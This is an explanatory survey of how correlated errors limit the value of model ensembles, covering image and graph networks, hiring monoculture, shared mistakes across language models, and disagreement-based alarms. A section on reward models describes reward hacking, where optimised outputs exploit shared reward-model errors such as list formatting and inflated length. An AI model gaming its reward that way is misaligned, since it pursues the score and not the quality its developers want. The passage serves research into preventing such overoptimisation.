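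*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) uses a similar quantity for classifiers. A common loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. If two members give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their average loss is 0.51. The ensemble averages these probabilities to 0.65, for a loss of 0.43. The difference of 0.08 is the gain from averaging, and it would be zero if both members gave the same probability.

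### What ensembles gain on damaged pictures

In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared methods for estimating a network's uncertainty under distribution shift, and found that deep ensembles did better than approximations to Bayesian statistics that need less computation. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, 2026) followed the same procedure with ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the ordinary pictures and on CIFAR-10-C, a version with artificial damage such as noise and blur at five levels of severity.

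In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) report a similar test on ImageNet and ImageNet-C, a version with corrupted images. Their ensemble had three transformers, each trained separately from scratch.

| Test pictures | One network | Ensemble | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.1% | 95.2% | 19% |
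| CIFAR-10-C, most severe | 55.8% | 57.5% | 4% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 80.7% | 82.2% | 8% |
| ImageNet-C, mildest | 70.4% | 73.1% | 9% |
| ImageNet-C, middle level | 56.6% | 60.4% | 9% |
| ImageNet-C, most severe | 32.0% | 36.0% | 6% |

Between the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and the most damaged ones, the single network lost 38.3 percentage points and the ensemble lost 37.7. On ImageNet the losses were 48.7 and 46.2 points. The ensembles were better at every level of damage but deteriorated almost as much as the single networks.

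The three ImageNet networks' errors evidently overlapped. If the errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have been right on about 79% of the mildly damaged photographs. The actual ensemble was right on 73.1%, so it achieved about a third of the gain over a single network that independent errors would have produced.

Ensembles do more for calibration than for accuracy. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so a well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On the most damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, it was 32.3 percentage points for the single network and 20.6 for the ensemble. The single network was right 56% of the time and the ensemble 57.5%. If the gap was all overconfidence,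 their average confidence was about 88% and 78% respectively, so the ensemble was still far too overconfident to be well calibrated.

Monte Carlo dropout matched the ensemble's accuracy with less computation. It trains one network, then runs it repeatedly with random parts switched off and averages the results. It scored 57.8% on the most damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, within the margin of error of the ensemble's 57.5%. It had a calibration error of 25.1 points.

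### Graph networks that learn nearly the same thing

Most of the evidence for deep ensembles comes from tests on images. Vieira and colleagues tested them on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as road junctions joined by roads or atoms joined by chemical bonds. They used message-passing networks, which repeatedly update each point's values using those of its neighbours.

Vieira and colleagues compared single networks with ensembles of five on eight graph datasets, measuring how much probability each assigned to the correct answers. The gain from using an ensemble was under 1% for classification and typically about 5% for predicting numbers, with a best case of about 14%. It stayed below 3% when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data, and ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results. In earlier work on images, ensembles assigned about 20%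 more probability to the correct answers than single networks did.

When predicting traffic speeds at junctions in a road network, the ensemble gave the true speeds less probability overall than a trivial model that predicted the same average and spread for every junction. The ensemble's speed estimates were more accurate, but its overconfidence in them outweighed this advantage.

The ensemble members had different parameters. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the parameters of several members into one network, the resulting network generally did worse than a single member, which suggests that training had reached different solutions. But these solutions gave nearly the same predictions, much as programs written in different languages failed on the same inputs in the experiments with coding agents.

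A small example shows why message passing can cause this. Take three junctions in a row, with measured speeds of 50 and 60 km/h at the two ends and no measurement in the middle. Every member fits the measured speeds and predicts some speed m for the middle. Message passing favours predictions that change little between neighbours. A measure of the total change, called the Dirichlet energy, is

(m − 50)² + (60 − m)² = 50 + 2(m − 55)².

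The energy is at least 50. If its average over the members is at most 58, the average of (m − 55)² is at most (58 − 50)/2, or 4. The members' predictions therefore have a standard deviation of at most 2 km/h. If a traffic jam has slowed the middle junction to 20 km/h, nearly all the predictions will be wrong by a similar amount.

Vieira and colleagues prove a general version. If the members fit the training points exactly, their total variance over the other points is at most

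(E − E_min)/λ,

where E is a limit on the average energy of their predictions, E_min is the lowest energy that fits the training points, and λ measures how well the graph connects the other points to the training points. In the example these are 58, 50 and 2. The bound covers predictions for individual points, not for whole graphs such as molecules, and it allows more disagreement where neighbouring points tend to differ. The dataset with the largest gain was of that kind.

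For ordinary graph networks, Vieira and colleagues suggest training several copies and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. This may preserve most of the benefit while taking no more compute to run than a single network.

### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of four networks takes four times as much computing to train and run as one, and a developer could use that computing for a single larger network instead. Taiga Abe and colleagues argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a larger network can match the benefits attributed to ensembles, including better performance on shifted data. In their account, an ensemble does better on unfamiliar data mainly because it does better on familiar data. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that, across many kinds of models, performance on unfamiliar data rises linearly with performance on familiar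 data.

The opposing view is that enlarging one network and combining several networks bring fundamentally different advantages for the same number of parameters. Zamyatin and colleagues cite 2020 work by Ekaterina Lobacheva and others in support of this view.

*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (Şuteu and Şerban, 2026) includes results from an earlier study that allow a rough comparison. They cover ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

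| Model | Computation per picture (one ResNet-50 = 1) | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 1 | 78.3% | 8.9 |
| Four ResNet-50s | 4 | 80.9% | 2.6 |
| One WideResNet | 4.6 | 80.3% | 15.6 |
| Four WideResNets | 18.3 | 82.5% | 22.9 |

An ensemble of four ResNet-50s needs about as much computation as one WideResNet and is about as accurate, but it is much better calibrated. This supports using ensembles, though the ensemble has 2.6 times as many parameters, and ResNet-50 and WideResNet differ in more than size.

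Combining four WideResNets improved accuracy but worsened calibration. Overconfidence alone can't explain the ensemble's calibration error of 22.9 points, because a model's confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most its error rate, here 17.5%. The ensemble must therefore have been underconfident on some images. Averaging tends to lower confidence, which helps when the members are overconfident but worsens calibration when they are already underconfident.

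A single network's training can matter as much as its size. Gabetni and colleagues also removed about a tenth of a network's parameters, then trained it further on randomly altered photographs. It scored 35.2% on the most damaged ImageNet pictures, close to the ensemble's 36.0%. Across all five levels of damage, though, it averaged 54.1%, compared with 57.1% for the ensemble and 53.5% for the original network.

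None of these comparisons settles the dispute, because none matches a single network and an ensemble in design, training, compute and accuracy on familiar data at once. They do show that a buyer shouldn't attribute all of an ensemble's advantage to diversity, since a stronger single network might have produced some of it.

### Ways to make the members differ

Different random starts are the simplest source of variety. Developers can also change the data, the design or the aim of the training.

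One way to vary the training data is to give each member a bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the original set and drawn from it at random, with repeats allowed. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the original examples, so the members differ more but each learns from less. Jain and Bates instead weighted the examples at random for each network, so every network trained on all of them but some examples had more influence. They divided the resulting uncertainty into a part caused by the reweighting and a part caused by random starts and ordering. The second part was usually larger, which suggests that redrawing examples from the same collection adds less variety than one might expect. Data from another hospital or another camera could add much more, because it contains examples that the first collection lacks.

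Members can also have different designs. A transformer has many attention heads, which relate parts of an input to one another. Gabetni and colleagues copied one trained transformer three times, removed a third of the heads from each copy, trained the copies separately and merged them into one network. The best version averaged 56.5% on damaged ImageNet pictures, compared with 57.1% for three separately trained transformers, and took only about 7% longer to run than one ordinary network. In this case, members copied from one transformer provided most of the gain that separately trained ones did.

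If ensemble members share too many weights, their predictions can become too similar for combining them to help. BatchEnsemble gives all members one table of weights, whose rows and columns each member rescales. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, four members need about 1.01 million numbers, compared with 4 million if each had its own table. In tests by Zamyatin and colleagues, the members' predictions were almost identical, and their combined accuracy on the most heavily damaged CIFAR-10 pictures was 54.7%, slightly below that of a single network. BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported better results with larger networks and longer training, so the weakness may depend on scale.

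Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples, such as blurred or rotated pictures. Different members of an ensemble could train on different alterations, so that at least one has trained on each. If only one of three members had trained on blurred pictures, the other two could outvote it when classifying them. Averaging the members' outputs could still give the right answer, provided the other two made low-confidence predictions on blurred pictures instead of confident mistakes.

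The most direct method is to penalise members for giving similar outputs. Yong Liu and Xin Yao proposed a penalty of this kind in 1999. In terms of the ambiguity decomposition, training minimises

average error − λ × average disagreement.

When λ = 0, the members train separately. When λ = 1, they minimise only the ensemble's error, so two networks that estimate a 10 kg parcel at 0 and 20 kg score as well as two that both estimate 10 kg. When λ is greater than 1, they can improve their score without limit by moving their estimates further apart.

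### When more disagreement does harm

The decomposition subtracts disagreement from the members' average error, but changing the members to increase disagreement usually increases their average error too, so more disagreement doesn't always help. Şuteu and Şerban use a more general version, in which an ensemble's expected loss is the members' average bias plus their average variance minus their diversity. Pushing members apart affects all three terms, so the best amount of diversity is usually below the maximum.

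One type of ensemble lets researchers adjust how much its members differ. The members share one network, but each has its own set of numbers that control how heavily it uses each internal feature. A penalty discourages the members from all relying on the same features, and a setting called the temperature determines how much they differ. On CIFAR-100 with WideResNet, an intermediate setting gave the best results. At the standard setting, the ensemble reached 84.4% accuracy with about a quarter as many parameters as four separate networks, which reached 82.5% in an earlier study.

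Disagreement does little to improve an ensemble of strong networks. Suppose three networks each give the right answer a probability of 0.99. A penalty for similarity can make them differ only by lowering some of those probabilities. If one falls to 0.6, the ensemble's average probability falls to 0.86. Şuteu and Şerban cite a 2024 study by Abe and colleagues, which found that forcing high-capacity networks to produce different outputs makes the ensemble worse.

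Dividing up a network has a similar drawback. Packed Ensembles split one network's internal channels into separate groups, one for each member. When Şuteu and Şerban increased the number of members from 2 to 16 without widening the network, the ensemble's performance eventually collapsed because each member had too few channels. Their own shared version improved with more members and then levelled off. Gabetni and colleagues found that a packed transformer averaged 50.2% on ImageNet-C, compared with 53.5% for one ordinary network.

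### Attacks on several members at once

Adversarial examples that fool one network often fool others that rely on the same faint patterns, so an attacker may be able to fool an ensemble after studying only one network similar to its members. In that case, adding another copy trained from a new random start gives little extra protection.

The earlier linear model with 10,000 pixels shows how real differences between models could reduce an attack's effect. Each weight was 0.01 or −0.01, so changing every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction moved the total by 1.0. If we average three such models whose weights have unrelated signs, an attack designed for one moves that model's total by 1.0 but hardly affects the other two, so the average moves by about 0.33.

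An attacker who knows all three models can do better by attacking the average itself. The signs of all three weights agree on a quarter of the pixels, where the average weight has a size of 0.01. On the other pixels two signs outvote the third, and the size is a third of 0.01. The mean size is therefore 0.005, and the worst change moves the average by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5.

Using three unrelated models would halve the effect of the best attack, and adding more would reduce it further. But if all three use the same faint pattern, their weights have the same signs and the effect is again 1.0.

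In 2019, Tianyu Pang and colleagues proposed a penalty that makes members' outputs more diverse to help the ensemble resist attacks. The following year, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated it and 12 other published defences with attacks tailored to each one. Diversity can make an attack designed for one system less effective against others, as it did when KataGo's adversary played other Go programs. It protects much less against an attacker who can search for a change that defeats all the members.

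### A group missing from everyone's training data

Some failures do not depend on how similar the networks are. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the case of a person who applies to several banks whose models all learned from the same data. The person is harmed only if every model is wrong about them.

Suppose a rare group of qualified applicants makes up a share p of the population, and the training set contains tn examples, where n is a basic number and t a multiplier. The chance that the set contains nobody from the group is

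(1 − p)^(tn).

If the group is missing from the data, nothing in it shows that members should be treated differently from people who don't qualify, so all the models may reject them. The table is based on a group that makes up 0.1% of the population and a basic set of 1,000 examples.

| Multiplier t | Training examples | Chance that the group is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 13.5% |
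| 5 | 5,000 | 0.67% |
| 7 | 7,000 | 0.09% |

Training 100 models instead of five on the same examples changes none of these figures. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, t must grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to reduce the chance of a joint failure to γ, whatever accurate learning method the developer uses.

The proof uses a task in which exactly one point among many should get the answer "yes". If that point is missing from the training data, the learner has only "no" examples, which don't show which unseen point is the exception. Each model can answer "yes" on only a few points without becoming inaccurate overall. If the number of models is also limited, every model answers "no" on most of the unseen points, and with a probability of at least one half the exception is among them.

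The formula assumes that the training data come from the same population as the cases the system will handle. If all the patients from some group go to other hospitals, p is zero for this hospital's records, and the group will be missing however many records the hospital adds. Even when a group is present, one or two examples may not be enough to learn from, so the real risk can be higher than the table shows.

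Rerunning training with different random seeds can help when an error comes from the seed rather than the data. Cohen and colleagues consider replicable learners, for which two runs with the same seed but different training sets have only a small probability, at most ρ, of giving different predictions. Let q be the probability that a single run gets a particular input wrong, averaged over training sets and seeds.

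It seems odd that consistency should produce variety, but it means that the seed determines the answer and the particular training set hardly matters. Call a seed bad if it gives the wrong answer for most training sets. A bad seed is wrong at least half the time, so bad seeds can make up at most 2q of all seeds. With a typical training set, only a small share of the other seeds depart from their usual answer. Each new seed is therefore an almost independent attempt. For at least a share 1 − √ρ of training sets, the chance that k runs all fail is at most

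(2q + √ρ)^k.

If q is 0.1 and ρ is 0.0001, then for at least 99% of training sets, the probability that five runs all fail is at most about 0.04%.

The number of examples needed for such consistency grows at least roughly as 1/ρ², which is 100 million for this value of ρ, before allowing for constants and other factors. Training five networks on five independent sets needs only five times the usual data, and the chance that all of them fail is q⁵, or 0.001%. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate data unless the developer needs replicability for some other reason. Replicability doesn't help with the missing group either. A learner that recognises the group only when the training set happens to include it gives different answers for different sets, so it isn't replicable for that group.

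Developers who can't collect more data can split what they have between models. For some learning problems in which a perfect rule exists, training two models on separate halves gives a lower guaranteed upper limit on how often both fail than training one model on everything and using it twice. Splitting can't add a group that is missing from the data. If five networks each get 1,000 of 5,000 examples, the chance that a 0.1% group is missing from all of them is still 0.67%. If the data contain exactly one example from the group, only one network trains on it. An applicant from that group who needs one approval out of five may benefit, but in a majority vote the other four networks could outvote that one.

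## Errors that different language models share

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models separately. A bank or a school that gets a second opinion from another company's model, rather than from a copy of the same one, may therefore gain less diversity than it expects.

Language models likely share errors partly because they learn from much of the same public text. They can all pick up a misconception that is common on the internet, and they all lack facts that are missing there. Most large language models are also transformers, and most developers train them further on people's preferences between answers, which may give them similar habits. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, proposes these explanations but doesn't test them.

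Developers can also train one model on another's outputs. For example, Coste, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned open models on 10,000 sample answers from an OpenAI model for *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The new model can learn mistakes in such answers, though it is unclear how much of the overlap in errors between today's commercial models arises this way.

### One ranking for every employer

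Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They call this algorithmic monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop. They show that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock.

In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor that gives every customer the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

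Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking is correct half the time and random otherwise. The vendor's ranking is correct 53% of the time and random otherwise. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm ranks for itself | Other firm uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Firm uses the vendor | 64.7 | 63.3 |

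When two firms choose from the same candidates, each does better using a vendor's ranking than its own, whatever the other does. But if both use the vendor's ranking, both do slightly worse than if neither had, because the firm that chooses second always gets the second name on the shared list. When the firms make their own lists, the top names often differ, and then both get their first choice.

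The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the vendor is right 55% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the same kind of loss occurs for a broad class of rankings, but only at some levels of accuracy. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there doesn't seem serious.

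### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Firms that use different models avoid this problem only if the models really differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One is run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and the other is Stanford University's Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same option on the questions both got wrong.

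| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Researchers asked 20 models to rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and compared some of the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

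More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On Helm, the expected agreement for two models from different companies was 60% if both had average accuracy and about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, a shared company added about seven points, a shared architecture about eight, and one standard deviation of extra accuracy in both models about five. Models of similar size also agreed more often.

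Company names don't always show which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

Shared errors also distort tests in which one model marks another's answers, because the marker can't detect a mistake it would make itself. In these data, models used as markers overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company.

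Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms ranked applicants with a variety of models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% figure doesn't measure unfair rejection.

In a fuller version, where each firm hired one person, firms did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. These models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

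### Ten copies in a prediction market

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a group of language-model agents does better than one. In its market, each agent is given a question with one true and one false answer, and bets on the answer it rates as true. Buying an answer raises its price, so the final prices combine the agents' bets. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

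The researchers also ran four small open models separately and measured how their errors correlated. The last column shows the result of the effective-number formula for ten agents.

| Agents | Error correlation | Ten agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Copies of GLM-4 9B | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Copies of Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| Copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 1.6 |
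| Average for copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Average for different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |

Begin and colleagues report that a market of ten Llama agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. However, one of their tables lists the 67.6% under a market with nine honest agents and one that bet against the truth. Two sets of runs with ten honest agents scored 68.0% and 70.4%. The margins of error are about three to six points, so none of these results clearly differs from 70.2%. The market of copies gave no visible gain, but it may not have done any harm. A market of 40 honest agents scored 69.6%, so adding more agents didn't help either.

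Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Another model's correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but that model was barely better than guessing before preference training, and random guesses are seldom wrong together.

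These comparisons are between copies of one model, whose answers differ only through the random choice of words. If a model always gave the same answer to a question, its copies would have a correlation of 1. The experiment therefore shows that preference training makes a model more consistent with itself, but not that it makes models from different companies more alike.

### Forecasts of real events

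Spiro tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. Each model gave a probability of "yes", and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. It was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the effective-number formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

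But this way of measuring error produces a high correlation by itself, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Imagine two forecasters who pick random numbers between 0 and 1 without reading the questions. If half the outcomes are yes, the outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast a variance of 1/12. The correlation between their errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

That is almost as high as the 0.77 for the three models, although the two forecasters have nothing in common. Spiro doesn't correct for this, so the 0.77 is weak evidence that the models share reasoning.

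All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, and combining their estimates can't remove a bias they share. Before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters on the site had a similar pattern of bias across five topics, with a correlation of 0.87. This fits the idea that models learn their biases from human writing, but five topics are too few to establish it.

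### Three models mark student essays

In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) compared human marks with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They collected 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, used 153 to choose the instructions for each model, and tested the models on the other 608. They then combined the three models' marks in four ways, including an average that gave more weight to the models with smaller errors.

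This average was not more accurate than the best single model at any of the universities. But the best model differed between universities, and with the average, users did not need to know which it was.

Averaging the three models' marks couldn't reduce the error further because all three marked too close to the middle of the scale. When human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models typically put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart. The combined mark was on average 11.6 points too high for work that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for first-class work. All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent.

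An unsure marker can lower the average error by giving marks near the middle, since most students get middling marks. This makes the marks less accurate for unusually weak and strong students. When Corsi and colleagues stretched the machine marks to match the spread of the human ones, the average error went up.

### Scores that a model learns to exploit

Shared errors do more damage when an optimiser searches for them. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones. Developers use it to train a language model to write higher-scoring answers. A simpler method, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

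An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and optimising for the score favours both kinds. The harder the developer optimises, the less the answers resemble those that people compared to train the reward model, so optimisation itself creates a distribution shift. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the reward model must stay reliable on the outputs that optimisation produces, as well as on existing data. When the score keeps rising while true quality falls, researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

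Coste and colleagues tried to prevent this with five reward models, all fine-tuned from one pretrained network with different random seeds. They tested the plain average of the five scores and two more cautious rules. One rule used the lowest score, and the other used

average score − λ × variance of the scores,

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. If one reward model mistakenly gives an answer a very high score, either rule limits its influence.

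When a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, ensembles of five reward models improved the final quality of best-of-n answers by up to about 75%. The cautious rules for combining the models' scores showed no overoptimisation even with 12,500 answers to choose from, though the plain average did. When the researchers trained the language model instead of selecting from its answers, they also needed a small penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. A larger reward model both supplied the training labels and measured quality, so the experiment couldn't reveal errors that it shared with the five smaller models.

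Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and tested whether shared pretraining matters. They pretrained a network five times from different seeds, then fine-tuned each result five times to produce 25 reward models. The models all did about equally well on familiar data but disagreed more on optimised answers, especially when they came from different pretraining runs.

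In one test, reward models chose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the choice with an ordinary summary. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of five pretrained separately. Compared with the single model, the ensemble with shared pretraining lost about a seventh fewer comparisons, and the separately pretrained ensemble lost about a third fewer.

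Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared serious errors. After an assistant was trained with an ensemble of them, about half of its answers were in list form, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length in one task. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to these patterns, so combining the scores didn't prevent them. The models all had the same design and were trained on text from the same source and the same preference data.

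Combining models from different families doesn't eliminate shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average score given by four models from different families, including the model being trained. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, then declined while the average score continued to rise. In many ensembles that use less compute, the members have even more in common. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some whose members share almost the whole network and differ only in their final layers.

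### How far a search can stretch a shared error

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains in score carry over to true quality if the reward model is close enough to the truth, and derives how fast averaging brings it closer. A shared error limits how close it can get. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part c that all J judges share and a part u of its own. The variance of the average error is then

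v = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the search picks the best of K answers, the average amount by which the winning score overstates quality is at most

√(2v ln K),

apart from any constant offset. Suppose the two parts of the error each have a variance of 0.5:

| Judges | Limit for the best of 32 answers | Limit for the best of 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.63 | 3.72 |
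| Four | 2.08 | 2.94 |
| Unlimited | 1.86 | 2.63 |

An unlimited number of judges choosing among 1,000 answers has the same limit as one judge choosing among 32. A developer who adds judges but also has them choose among more answers can therefore lose all the protection the extra judges gave.

In a test with real models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems, but choosing by the average of the five scores gave a correct answer for only 10%. That was still about three percentage points better than the judges did individually, and no more complex way of combining the scores was clearly better than averaging them. The model that wrote the answers was very small, so the test is weak evidence about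 leading systems.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Models can also make the same mistakes because a question is hard or its official answer is wrong, even if their training has nothing in common. The chance figures used by Kim and colleagues assume that a model picks among the wrong options at random, but some options are more tempting than others. Suppose three quarters of all wrong answers go to one option and the other two get an eighth each. Two models that err independently would then agree on

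0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² ≈ 59%

of the questions they both miss, close to the 60% on Helm.

When most models give the same wrong answer, a majority vote will choose it whether the cause is a tempting option or shared training. The cause does affect the choice of remedy, because adding a model from another company won't help with a question that misleads nearly every model.

When the answer key is wrong, models that appear to share an error may both be right. On a four-option test with a wrong key for 2% of the questions, two models that know 60% of the answers and otherwise err independently and at random would agree on about 35% of the questions they both appear to miss. Two that know 92% would agree on about 76%, because the key is wrong for most of the questions they both appear to miss. Wrong keys could therefore explain part of the rise in agreement with accuracy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge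 that their measure doesn't allow for some questions being harder than others, and their main analysis doesn't correct for wrong keys.

The market study doesn't adjust for difficulty, but it compares copies of one model with different models. Hard or badly labelled questions affect both alike, so they can't account for the whole gap between correlations of 0.68 and 0.40. They also can't fully explain the rise after preference training, because the questions stayed the same.

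Each model's error is measured against the human mark, just as a forecast's error is measured against the outcome. Corsi and colleagues control for that mark, which lowers the correlations from 0.90–0.93 to 0.74–0.78. This control can't correct for the human markers' mistakes. If a marker was too harsh on an essay, three models that judged it fairly would all seem too generous. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the reference looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. They suggest comparing the judges with two references whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact check and a separate judge.

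In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, the closest check on difficulty, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Such correlations compare each question with its own average, so difficulty alone doesn't create them. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. It followed the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on one small model. After Ali corrected for such guesses, only a marginal pattern remained, linked to that model and to two pairs of near-duplicates. This suggests that difficulty and skill explain many shared failures. But Ali scored answers only as right or wrong, so the analysis can't show whether models choose the same wrong answer.

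### What has lowered the correlation

In the market study, using different models produced the clearest reduction in correlation between agents, from 0.68 to 0.40. At 0.40, even an unlimited number of agents would be equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones. Pretraining reward models separately helped, but it is expensive and the models still shared the same flaws.

Giving copies of one model different instructions can reduce the correlation between them. Begin and colleagues gave ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, and the correlation between them fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with the roles and 70.4% without them, a difference well within the margin of error. The result may not hold for other tasks, since asking coding models for unconventional solutions barely changed which tests their programs failed.

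A lower correlation isn't always an improvement. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, reduced the correlation between Llama agents from 0.85 to 0.21, but accuracy fell from 71.2% to 61.9%. Much of the reduction came from new, unrelated mistakes rather than from fewer shared ones.

If a shared error is consistent, correcting it directly can work better than adding models. Claude's marks for the student assignments were too low on average, and Corsi and colleagues estimated the shortfall from the 153 assignments set aside earlier. Adding 3.9 points to every mark reduced Claude's average error on the other 608 assignments from 7.4 points to 6.7.

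## Using disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs and hand over

Models that share many errors gain little from a majority vote, but their disagreements can still flag inputs that need checking. This takes only two models, one fewer than a majority vote needs. If two label readers return different postcodes for one parcel, at least one of them is wrong, and the sorter can pass the parcel to a clerk instead of guessing which postcode is right.

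### From disagreement to an alarm

The alarm works in four steps:

1. Run two or more models on the same input.
2. Reduce the differences between their outputs to a single score.
3. Compare the score with a threshold.
4. If the score is too high, abstain, slow down or switch to a fallback, meaning a different system, person or safe state that takes over.

When the outputs are numbers, the disagreement score can be their variance. For classifiers, a common choice is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the members. Suppose two readers each give postcodes A and B a 50% chance because the label is smudged. They are unsure but agree, so the score is zero. If one reader gives A 90% and the other gives B 90%, the average is still 50% for each, but the score is high.

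Designers can use familiar data to set the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate, for example at a level that only 1% of ordinary parcels exceed. They can't set the share of failures that the alarm misses in the same way, because that depends on inputs nobody has collected yet.

### Why models that agree can start to differ

Training pushes models towards similar answers on familiar inputs but constrains their answers less on unfamiliar ones. Zamyatin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. Average disagreement among the members of a deep ensemble was more than seven times as high on the house numbers as on CIFAR-10 pictures.

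AUROC, a standard measure of such an alarm, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. The deep ensemble reached 92.4%, but a single network reached 89.3% using only its own uncertainty, so the other members added about three points.

In *Perturb and Correct*, Quint (2026) makes an ensemble from one trained network. The method randomly changes the weights in a hidden layer, then adjusts the next layer to cancel the effect on a sample of the training data. Each repetition produces another member of the ensemble.

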